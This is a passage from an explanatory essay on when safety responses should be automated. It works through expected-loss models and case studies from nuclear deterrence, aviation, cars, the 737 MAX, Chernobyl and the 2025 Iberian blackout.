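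The charge does refute the stronger claim that nobody ever decided anything. If a manager says after an accident that the plant had taken the decision out of human hands, taking it out was itself a choice that the plant's managers made.

There may also be more policy decisions than the porridge example suggests. Someone has to decide when to bypass the trip for maintenance and whether to change the limit after a near miss. If staff review the limit every time the valve opens, forty openings lead to forty reviews. They then make as many decisions as before, but can make them when no tank is about to burst.

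### The doomsday device and Perimeter

A policy is hardest to separate from the decisions under it when the response can fire only once. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined such a case in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). To deter an attack, his "doomsday machine" would automatically destroy all life on earth if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, and nobody could stop it. Thomas Schelling explained the logic of such a deterrent in *The Strategy of Conflict*, published the same year. He argued that people can sometimes gain by giving up their freedom to choose, because an opponent then has to adapt to what they will do. This reason for automating a response doesn't apply to the pressure vessel, where there is no opponent to deter.

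The threat depends on nobody being able to reconsider. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, sets out a view on which people should keep a commitment that now works against their interests only if they expect their lives to go better than if they had made no commitment. Someone whose threat has failed to prevent an attack gains nothing by destroying the world, so a person who reasoned this way wouldn't do it. This is why the machine's designer would leave people out. All the deliberation has to happen before anyone switches the machine on, and nobody can revise the policy after seeing how it works. Kahn rejected the machine, mainly because nobody could control it.

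Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) suggest in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a state has more reason to accept the risks of automating parts of a nuclear launch if it fears losing its ability to retaliate, and perhaps also if its leaders trust only a few of their own people. They also warn that systems built on hand-written rules often perform poorly in new situations, such as a nuclear attack.

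The closest known real system is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from interviews with a small number of former Soviet officers and officials, so the details are uncertain. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that the Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic system but decided against it. Perimeter reportedly worked like this:

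1. In a crisis, the leadership activated the system.
2. Sensors checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as tremors and radiation.
3. The system checked whether communication links with the military's General Staff still worked.
4. If there were signs of explosions and the links were dead, the authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers could then launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the country's nuclear missiles as they flew.

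On this account, Perimeter automated the sensing and much of the sense-making, and its designers decided in advance when authority would change hands. People still had to decide whether to launch, though it is hard to say how much they would really have decided. The leadership would already have given permission, and officers sealed in a bunker could have done little to check whether the sensors were right, like an untrained rescuer whose defibrillator has just recommended a shock. But the officers could have refused, and Leveringhaus thinks people lose that ability when a weapon needs no operator.

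Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly have deterred anyone in the way Schelling described. According to the sources in Nicholas Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (*Wired*, 2009), its purpose was to calm the leaders themselves. If radar showed what might be incoming missiles, they could wait for confirmation, because retaliation would still be possible if they died. If this is right, they arranged in advance for retaliation after their deaths partly to give themselves time to deliberate when a warning was uncertain.

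### Who has to answer for the response

Moving the decision to the designer doesn't guarantee that anyone will be answerable for what the response does. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), where he argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. If a machine learns its own rules and keeps changing them as it works, its manufacturer and operator may both have too little control to be blamed fairly, and we can't sensibly blame the machine.

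The vessel's automatic trip doesn't create this kind of gap, because its rule stays the same and anyone can look it up. But a similar gap can arise when several people each decide a part, as with the valve that opened at 10.5 bar.

An institution can sometimes answer for a harm it never decided to cause. Leveringhaus gives the example of Robert Bales, a US soldier who left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation and murdered civilians. The United States paid compensation although he had acted outside the chain of command. A plant's owner could likewise pay for a burst tank before anyone has established who was at fault, but the owner still wouldn't know whose judgement to correct.

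*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions that designers can try to meet beforehand. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so a valve that opens onto a maintenance crew fails it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to be able to understand what it can do and to appreciate that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

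A plant satisfies the tracing condition if a safety engineer calculated the limit and signed for it, but may not if the limit is an unchecked factory setting. In that case, the manufacturer's engineers and the plant manager each meet only part of what the condition requires of one person. The engineers understand the controller but have never seen the tank, while the manager expects to take the blame for an accident but doesn't know why the limit is 10 bar.

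Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, draws a similar requirement from the UK's principles for assessing nuclear safety, which is that people who make decisions about risks should understand those risks well enough to decide validly and accept accountability. He worries that automated tools may produce safety documents faster than anyone can understand them. People also tend to overestimate their grasp of a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Bloomfield proposes that participants write down what they understand so that others can challenge it. Doing this for the 10 bar limit would soon show a manager how little they knew about it.

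In practice, people often blame whoever was closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A person who had limited control over the technology becomes a "moral crumple zone" when they protect it by absorbing the blame. Her cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The operators took much of the blame for both.

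In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Investigators found that the safety driver had been distracted by a phone, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had a duty to watch the road, but Uber had chosen to disable the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's computer was driving.

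The relocation argument helps correct this tendency, because it leads investigators to look for earlier decisions. But they can make the same mistake with those decisions. If the pressure vessel bursts, the easiest designer to find is the engineer whose initials are next to "10 bar" on a drawing. That engineer may have had no more say than the operator over the five-second average, the maintenance budget or the decision to keep using an old tank.

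## When waiting for a person costs more than acting without one

The best argument for taking deliberation out of a safety response is that a person may not finish deliberating in time. This argument applies even when the person would judge better than the machine. Whether it holds depends on whether there is enough time for someone to notice the first sign of the hazard, work out what it means, choose a response and carry it out.

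Suppose the pressure in a tank is rising by 1 bar a minute. An alarm sounds at 10 bar and the tank will burst at 11, which leaves 60 seconds. If it takes 11 seconds to open the valve and let out enough gas, the operator has 49 seconds for everything else.

The time a person has to respond to a warning varies widely between settings. In *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation*, Inagaki (2006) compares the warnings that pilots and drivers get. An airliner's ground-proximity system gives its urgent warning 20 to 30 seconds before the aircraft would hit the terrain, and TCAS gives instructions for avoiding another aircraft 15 to 35 seconds before the two are closest. Pilots can use some of that time to check the warning against their displays. A car's collision warning comes at most a few seconds before impact, and drivers usually have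 far less training than pilots.

Inagaki cites a Japanese analysis of 359 head-on and rear-end collisions in which 37.9 per cent of the drivers neither braked nor steered. That figure overstates how often drivers fail to react, because those who reacted in time had no collision and so aren't in the data. Still, it suggests that in a good share of the collisions that do happen, a warning would have had to rouse a driver who was doing nothing.

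### A slower but better judge

*Human versus automation in responding to failures*, by Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), gives a criterion for choosing between a person and a machine. It compares their expected losses, using each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs of errors and the probability of a failure. Those inputs don't include time, but we can add it with one more quantity, F, the probability that the person finishes within the available time. Let m be the miss rate and f the false-trip rate, with H for the human and A for the automatic system. As before, p is the probability of a hazard, and C_MH and C_FT are the costs of a missed hazard and a false trip. Then

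expected loss with a person = p · [1 − F(1 − m_H)] · C_MH + (1 − p) · F · f_H · C_FT

expected loss with a machine = p · m_A · C_MH + (1 − p) · f_A · C_FT

The machine is always in time, but the person may be late. The person prevents the harm only by deciding correctly and in time, which has probability F(1 − m_H). A person who is late never opens the valve, so lateness counts as a miss if there is a hazard and does no harm if there isn't.

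Suppose that one alarm in five signals a real hazard, so p is 0.2 once the alarm has sounded, and that a miss carries a loss of 1,000 and a false trip a loss of 10. The operator misjudges 2 per cent of hazards and 2 per cent of safe cases. The machine misses 5 per cent of hazards and opens the valve in 20 per cent of safe cases. The machine's expected loss is 11.6 per alarm. The operator's is 4.2 if every response is in time, but 23.7 if only 90 per cent are. The two losses are equal when F, the probability that the operator responds in time, is about 0.96. The operator is the better judge, but becomes the worse choice if late more than about one time in 26.

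The break-even point is so high because late responses do much more harm here than the machine's false trips. It falls quickly if false trips do more harm.

| Cost of a false trip | Machine's expected loss | How often the person must be in time to do better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.6 | 96% |
| 100 | 26 | 90% |
| 500 | 90 | 59% |

The last row might describe a trip that shuts down a whole refinery. In that case, an operator who is late four times in ten is still slightly better than the machine. Deciding whether to act without a person therefore requires an estimate of the harm from acting wrongly, as well as knowing that time is short.

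Engineers can also easily overestimate F if they look only at how long people typically take. Suppose half of the operators' responses to the vessel's alarm take less than 20 seconds, but one in ten takes more than 38 seconds and one in 26 takes more than the available 49. F is then about 0.96, and the operator only just matches the machine, although an engineer who compared the typical 20 seconds with the available 49 would think there was plenty of time.

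The plant could also combine the two, giving the operator the first 49 seconds and having the machine act only if that time runs out. The expected loss is then F times that of a punctual operator plus (1 − F) times that of the machine. If F is 0.9, the expected loss is 4.9, much lower than with either the machine or the operator alone. This is level 6 on the automation scale, with a veto window of 49 seconds, and it requires a response that still works at the last moment.

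### Engine failure near take-off speed

In the formula, a late response is no worse than none, but on a runway it can be much worse. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the crew must either stop on the remaining runway or take off without that engine. They should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and continue if it has reached V1. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin stopping and still come to rest on the runway, so the pilot must have decided by then. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can continue with one engine out and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway. A pilot who starts braking after V1 may run off the end of the runway when the aircraft could have taken off.

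Inagaki says the pilots have one or two seconds to notice the warning, analyse it, decide and begin to stop. In a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua (1999), *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, he reports that crews reject about one take-off in 3,000, and that about one rejection in 1,000 ends in an overrun accident or incident, or about one in three million take-offs. In 58 per cent of those overruns, the crew had rejected the take-off above V1.

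Inagaki built a probability model to find out whether a machine should make this decision. In the model, engine warnings are sometimes false. The pilot takes time to respond and may misjudge whether a warning is true or be unable to judge. When unable to judge, a trustful pilot assumes that the engine has failed, while a distrustful pilot assumes that it is working. Inagaki compares the expected loss, given a warning, for both kinds of pilot and an automated system.

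| When the warning comes | Who can begin stopping by V1 | Who has the lower expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot and machine | The pilot, under either policy (a trustful pilot may only tie) |
| Nearer to V1 | The machine, and perhaps the pilot | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | Only the machine | Depends on the situation |
| Even closer to V1 | Neither | The machine |

The third row is surprising because Inagaki couldn't show that the machine should always be in charge, even though it can stop the aircraft in time and no pilot can. One likely reason is that a fast response to a false warning is still a mistake. The distrustful pilot has a lower expected loss than the trustful one in every row. Distrust here means continuing the take-off, so continuing is often a good policy close to V1.

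In the last row, neither the pilot nor the machine can stop in time, so the correct response is to continue the take-off. A pilot might still reject it, because the engine failed before V1 and the rule for failures before V1 is to stop. The machine is always better here because it detects that it is too late to stop and always continues, not because it reacts faster.

Invented figures show how narrow this last case is. Suppose V1 is 140 knots, the aircraft gains 4 knots a second, and a pilot takes two seconds to begin stopping while the machine takes a quarter of a second. If the warning comes between 132 and 139 knots, only the machine can begin stopping in time. The case in which the machine is proven better covers only the last knot before V1, which the aircraft passes through in a quarter of a second. In general, that case lasts exactly as long as the machine's delay.

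A better display can also remove some of the machine's advantage without giving it control. An "engine failure" warning means stop at one speed and go at another, and the pilot has to work out which. Inagaki shows that if the display said "go" instead, the pilot would do as well as the machine in the last case. The pilot would formally remain in command, but the machine would have done most of the deciding, as when a defibrillator tells a bystander to press the button. The better display doesn't settle who should be in charge in the range of about seven knots where only the machine can stop in time.

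Inagaki and colleagues then tested the idea in a flight simulator. Displays that showed "go" or "abort" significantly reduced overruns, but some still happened when the pilot had sole control. None happened when the computer could take over and continue the take-off once it was too late for the pilot to stop. These results agree with the model, though a simulator experiment can't show that such accidents would never happen. From the analysis, Inagaki concluded that authority over the decision should pass between the pilot and the computer depending on the situation, rather than always belonging to one of them.

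### Taking control without an instruction

If a machine is to take over in an emergency, either a person or an automated system has to hand it authority. Leaving this to the person is a problem because people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it. Anyone with enough attention to instruct and supervise a machine could probably have done the task without it. Inagaki takes this argument from William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive automation, and cites an experiment in which tired subjects were less likely to switch on the automation when they were supposed to.

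In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that a machine may sometimes have to take control from a driver who hasn't asked it to. They consider a car whose computer monitors both the traffic and the driver, and may be wrong about either. In their first case, the vehicle ahead slows sharply and the driver doesn't brake. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. It prevents the accident with these probabilities:

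with a warning: P(detects the danger) · P(sees that the driver isn't braking) · P(driver responds to the warning)

with automatic braking: P(detects the danger) · P(sees that the driver isn't braking)

If the computer detects 95 per cent of dangers and 99 per cent of failures to brake, and 70 per cent of drivers respond properly to a warning, then warnings prevent about 66 per cent of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 94 per cent. Braking can't do worse than warning, because the success rate for warning is the rate for braking multiplied by the share of drivers who respond properly. This result follows almost directly from the set-up, which assumes that the brakes work whenever the computer applies them and that the computer's errors in detecting dangers are independent of its errors in detecting failures to brake. The second assumption is reasonable for braking, since a car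 can easily tell whether the driver's foot is on the pedal.

The harm from acting wrongly is harder to assess. False detections are equally likely whether the computer responds by warning or braking. A false warning is only annoying, but sudden braking on a clear road might cause the car behind to hit this one. Inagaki and Sheridan discuss this harm without calculating it. Suppose that for every five false detections, a group of cars meets two real dangers with an inattentive driver. At the rates above, automatic braking would prevent 0.56 more accidents than warnings would, but it would also brake needlessly five times. Ignoring the annoyance of false warnings, automatic braking is worth having only if a needless braking does, on average, less than about 11 per cent of the harm of an accident. Most needless braking probably does less harm than that, but on a crowded motorway it might not.

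Taking the person out of the response can make the computer's judgement more accurate as well as making the response faster, and the formulas don't include this gain in accuracy. A computer can reduce its false detections by collecting more information and judging as late as possible. But a later warning is less useful, because the driver needs time to react. A computer that brakes by itself can use that time to collect more information.

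In the second case, a driver is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up in the next one. The computer can give a warning, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder ("soft protection"), or briefly ignore the driver's steering ("hard protection"). Hard protection again prevents the most accidents. But the computer now has to infer what the driver intends, for instance from glances at the mirror, which is much less certain than detecting a foot on a pedal. When it wrongly classifies the next lane as unsafe, hard protection stops the driver from making a safe lane change.

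In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but didn't fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but are reluctant to let it forbid what they want to do. The results therefore support unrequested action more strongly when a driver fails to act than when a driver acts mistakenly. Inagaki and Sheridan also note a conflict with the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which, as they quote it, required drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

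Regulators worried instead that drivers would stop paying attention. According to Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, this concern lay behind Japan's early decision to have automatic braking reduce the damage from collisions rather than try to avoid them. Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on emergency braking in this way. Someone who relies on cruise control gains time to relax or look for a turning, but emergency braking acts for only a few seconds, too short a time to do anything else. If it performs badly, the driver has no time to correct it, so relying on it means risking one's life for no benefit. This argument is plausible for a sensible driver, but less convincing for one who is already looking at a phone and feels a little safer because the car can brake.

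### Time rules in chemical and nuclear plants

Plant engineers rarely calculate F for each operator. They use rules that assume people respond to alarms unreliably. The process industry's international standard for safety systems, IEC 61511, uses the term "process safety time" for the interval between a failure and the hazardous event that will follow if nothing intervenes. The engineer subtracts the time that the sensor, the valve and the process itself need, and the remainder has to cover the operator's whole response, including any walk to a valve out in the plant. Companies commonly want at least ten minutes or so for a response from the control room before they count on the operator. The vessel's operator has 49 seconds, so the company would not count on a response, and the plant would need an automatic trip.

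Engineers credit operators with only a small reduction in risk, even when there is plenty of time to respond. In layer of protection analysis, a standard method for working out how many safeguards a hazard needs, they usually assume that a trained operator with a clear alarm and enough time will fail one time in ten. Most alarms run through a plant's ordinary control system, and under IEC 61511 engineers can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from that system. An automatic trip built to the second of the standard's four integrity levels must fail less than once in every 100 times it is needed.

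If the vessel's pressure reaches a dangerous level once every ten years, these conventions imply a burst about once in 100 years when only an operator responds to the alarm. With an automatic trip that fails once in 100 demands instead of an operator, the figure is about once in 1,000 years. The one-in-ten figure for operator failure is a cautious convention, not a measurement of any particular crew, so an excellent crew gets no more credit than an average one. But there is good reason for caution, because a plant's designer seldom knows who will be on shift in 15 years.

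Nuclear regulators allow people more time still. Under the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014), safety systems should start automatically and work without human intervention for fast-acting faults, typically those that develop in less than 30 minutes. Some reactors go much further, such as Westinghouse's AP1000, which is designed to keep the core cool for 72 hours after a design-basis accident without operator action.

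Pressing a button takes an operator only a second or two, so the half hour in the rule is there for diagnosis. After a serious fault, hundreds of alarms may sound within minutes, and different faults can produce similar readings. If the automatic systems keep the reactor safe in the meantime, the operators can identify the fault before they act. The rule removes deliberation from the first half hour so that people can deliberate properly afterwards, much as the Soviet Perimeter system was reportedly meant to let leaders wait for confirmation.

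A power station might automate a response to reduce the operator's mental load as well as to save time, and more automation isn't always faster. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a burst tube in a reactor's steam generator, with people and machines of varying reliability. On average, the procedure finished soonest at level 6 automation, where the machine acts unless the operator vetoes it in time. The operator's mental load was lowest at level 7, where the machine acts and then informs the operator.

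### What automatic braking has achieved

Cars provide the best evidence on what happens when a machine acts without waiting for a person, because there are so many of them. Before there was much crash data, a simulation suggested that waiting mattered. Inagaki reports 3,000 simulated runs with drivers who grew less attentive as their adaptive cruise control kept working well. When the car ahead braked suddenly, there were significantly more rear-end collisions with a system that only sounded an alert than with one that braked if the driver didn't respond. There were none with a system that braked at the same moment as it gave the alert. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how drivers' attention fades.

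Crash records support the same conclusion. In a study published in 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared police-reported crashes for cars with and without these systems. Cars with warnings alone had 27 per cent fewer crashes in which they ran into the car ahead, and cars with both warnings and automatic braking had 50 per cent fewer. This is close to a real-world version of Inagaki and Sheridan's comparison. The study wasn't an experiment, and people who buy cars with safety equipment may drive differently, but those differences would have to be very large to explain a halving.

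In January 2025, PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US road safety regulator pool their data, published a larger study. It found that automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 46 per cent in cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years and by 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023. Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles fell by only 9 per cent. A pedestrian is harder to detect than the back of a car and can step out with less warning, so the system misses more often and has less time to brake.

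The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted a rule in 2024 that would require automatic braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. Cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour, and brake for pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The carmakers' main trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025. It supports automatic braking but argued that no available technology could meet this standard in practice, and that cars would have to brake much earlier than drivers expect. The dispute is over the threshold for braking, because a car required to avoid every collision at high speed must act on weaker evidence and will therefore brake needlessly more often.

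### A fighter jet that waits for its pilot

The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, leaves the pilot in control until the last moment, then takes over. It entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, are concentrating on a target, or have lost consciousness in a hard turn and cannot respond to a warning.

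The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It also calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up hard. When that recovery path is about to touch the ground, the system flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot. Inagaki described an earlier version that first issued a command to pull up and took control only if the pilot didn't respond.

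Its designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. They put the system's purpose last because fighter pilots fly low and fast deliberately and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore set it to act only after an attentive pilot would already have done so. If the aircraft is still diving at that point, the pilot is almost certainly not in effective control. This delay gives the pilot every chance to act and prevents most false activations.

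In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive. By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, credited it with saving more than ten pilots. That count comes from the manufacturer and assumes the pilots wouldn't have recovered on their own, though there is little doubt of that when a pilot is unconscious and close to the ground.

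The same principle is harder to apply where nobody can calculate the last moment so exactly. An aircraft's path for the next few seconds follows from physics and the terrain is fixed, but a car's computer has to predict what other people will do.

### One second in Tempe

The self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 also waited before acting. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its sensors detected her pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movement. It therefore didn't predict that she would cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

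The software then did nothing for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to confirm the hazard and the safety driver time to take over. When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The design allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

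We can estimate the effect of the one-second delay. The car was travelling at 43 miles per hour and was about 23 metres from her when the software recognised the danger. If the car had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, the most Uber allowed, it would have hit her at about 15 miles per hour. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the actual speed would have been somewhat higher, but people usually survive being hit at speeds not far above that.

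The delay made sense only if someone could use it. Few drivers can recognise a hazard and brake within a second even when they are watching the road, and this driver had been looking at a phone, so F was close to zero. The car sounded its alert only after the second was over. Auto GCAS also delays, but it calculates how long it can safely wait, whereas Uber's delay was always one second, regardless of how much time the car had left.

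Uber removed the delay after the crash. It had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo fitted to the car at the factory. Volvo simulated how that braking would have responded to 20 variations of how Herzberg might have moved. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

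## How responses fixed in advance go wrong

Emergency braking would probably have saved Elaine Herzberg, because someone really was in the road and stopping was safe. Every response fixed in advance depends on the designer's assumptions that the reading is true, that the action is safe in the system's current state, that other responses won't make things worse, and that nobody will change their behaviour to exploit the response or get ahead of it. Each of these assumptions has failed in practice. In most of these cases, official investigators recorded enough to judge whether a person deliberating at that moment would have had the time, information and authority to do better.

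### A false reading on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up when the aircraft is already flying nose-high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. If the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) got too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft has a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

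On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 report that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor. The MCAS software pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain kept correcting it with a switch on his control column. He then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, the same software acted on another false reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

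A single activation of MCAS could tilt the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. Each time the pilot corrected the tilt, MCAS waited five seconds and activated again if the reading was still high. An earlier version could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees and also needed a second signal, from a sensor that measures how hard the aircraft is manoeuvring. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, it removed the need for the second signal and roughly quadrupled the maximum movement.

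Boeing accepted a single sensor partly because it assumed in its safety assessment that a crew would recognise a false activation as a runaway tail, a fault they had trained for, and correct it within a few seconds. The tail moves about 1.1 degrees in the first four seconds and completes its movement within ten. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests moved the tail without reproducing the sensor fault. On the real flights, that fault also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result "catastrophic".

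Boeing's safety case relied on the pilots as much as on the sensor. Lion Air's pilots had the authority to stop MCAS, using two switches beside the throttles that cut power to the motor that moves the tail. But they lacked information about the system because Boeing had left it out of the manual.

They may have had enough time. A different crew had flown the same aircraft, with the same faulty sensor, the evening before. After MCAS had pushed the nose down several times, that captain cut the power to the motor and adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. He didn't know what was wrong, but he could see that the tail was moving when it shouldn't. A third pilot was in the cockpit, which gave that crew more attention to spare. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then they were flying too fast to turn the tail by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS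 pushed the nose down again.

### The shutdown at Chernobyl

At Chernobyl in 1986, the hazard was real and the reactor needed to shut down, but the shutdown system briefly made things worse. The reactor's control rods slowed the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, and operators could shut the reactor down by dropping all the rods into the core from above. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised account by the agency's safety advisory group, explains the flaw. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the chain reaction in the lower part of the core briefly sped up.

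The size of this "positive scram" effect depended on the state of the reactor. If enough rods were already partly inserted, their absorbing tips started to slow the reaction as soon as the rods moved. On the night of 26 April, the operators were running a test at low power with most of the rods pulled out. Boiling was beginning near the bottom of the core, and in that state more steam increased the power. The reaction in the lower half of the core was almost independent of the upper half, so extra reactivity at the bottom had a large effect.

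An operator pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40 on the foreman's instructions, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and power-surge alarms came on three seconds later. The rods needed 18 seconds to insert fully. At a steady speed through the seven-metre core, they would have taken about three seconds just to push out the 1.25 metres of water. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, fuel began to rupture, and the damage jammed the rods about halfway down.

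Specialists still disagree about whether the rods triggered the surge or the extra steam from slowing coolant pumps was enough by itself. The IAEA group didn't choose between these explanations, but it thought the shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor". It also withdrew the claim in its first report, in 1986, that an automatic trip would have saved the reactor if the operators hadn't blocked it. That trip would presumably have dropped the same rods into the core.

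The foreman and the operator had the authority to decide whether to press the button, but no information that would have made them hesitate. The relevant measure was the reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in the core. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, and became unreliable during the test. The operators knew there was a minimum of 15 rods, but they thought it was there to help them keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had told them that with too few rods in the core, the shutdown could raise the power.

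Staff at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania, had already found the effect in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised to change the design, but he didn't, and the plants never adopted the operating limits he recommended. Many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. The designers had more than two years to deliberate about the flaw before the accident, when operators who didn't know about it had only seconds.

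### Power plants that disconnected in Spain

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity after power plants disconnected one after another because the voltage was too high. Disconnecting protects a plant's equipment, but it can raise the voltage for the plants still connected, so a response that makes sense for one plant can be harmful when many plants do it.

The reason is reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it holds the voltage down, and equipment that produces it pushes the voltage up. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, write the relationship as

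Q = P · tan(arccos(pf))

where P is the plant's output, Q is the reactive power it absorbs and pf is its power factor, a setting between 0 and 1. At a power factor of 0.98, Q is about a fifth of P. If such plants cut their output by 500 megawatts (MW), they absorb about 100 megavars (MVAr) less reactive power, whether the grid needs that absorption or not.

The timings and losses below come from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) by 49 specialists convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Only the entry for the first minute comes from Albustami and Taha's summary of that report.

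| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada disconnect (355 MW) |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

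The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 MVAr, so disconnecting them removed more absorption than the whole 500 MW reduction before it had. The next group disconnected nineteen seconds later. More than 50 million people lost power, some for 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

The panel named no single cause, but its findings on voltage control address why the voltage rose and nothing stopped it. Renewable plants didn't respond to voltage because the rules had them keep a fixed power factor. Several large conventional plants that were supposed to regulate voltage met their targets less than 75 per cent of the time, and the rules didn't say how quickly they had to respond. The grid operator had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. Only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32.

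According to Power Magazine, the panel found that some plants had set their protection to trip below the voltage that the rules required them to withstand, and that some disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. When the Granada transformer tripped, the high-voltage grid there was at only 417.9 kilovolts (kV), inside the normal European range of 380 to 420. The overvoltage was probably on the transformer's other side, which the grid operator wasn't necessarily monitoring. The panel couldn't establish the cause of most of the trips in the 928 MW group, as T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* notes, so the share of the lost power that was due to bad settings is unknown.

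Some plants did respond incorrectly, but correct settings alone might not have prevented a cascade. Spanish rules let the grid run at up to 435 kV, and required some plants to stay connected only up to that same voltage. Suppose the grid is at 433 kV, every plant is lawfully set to disconnect at 435 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kV. A rise of 2 kV disconnects the first plant, which takes the voltage to 438 kV and disconnects the rest, even though no setting is faulty. Higher limits would have delayed the disconnections, but something still had to bring the voltage down. The panel's simulations showed that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), quotes the panel's conclusion that the key phenomenon was "the non-effectiveness of voltage control".

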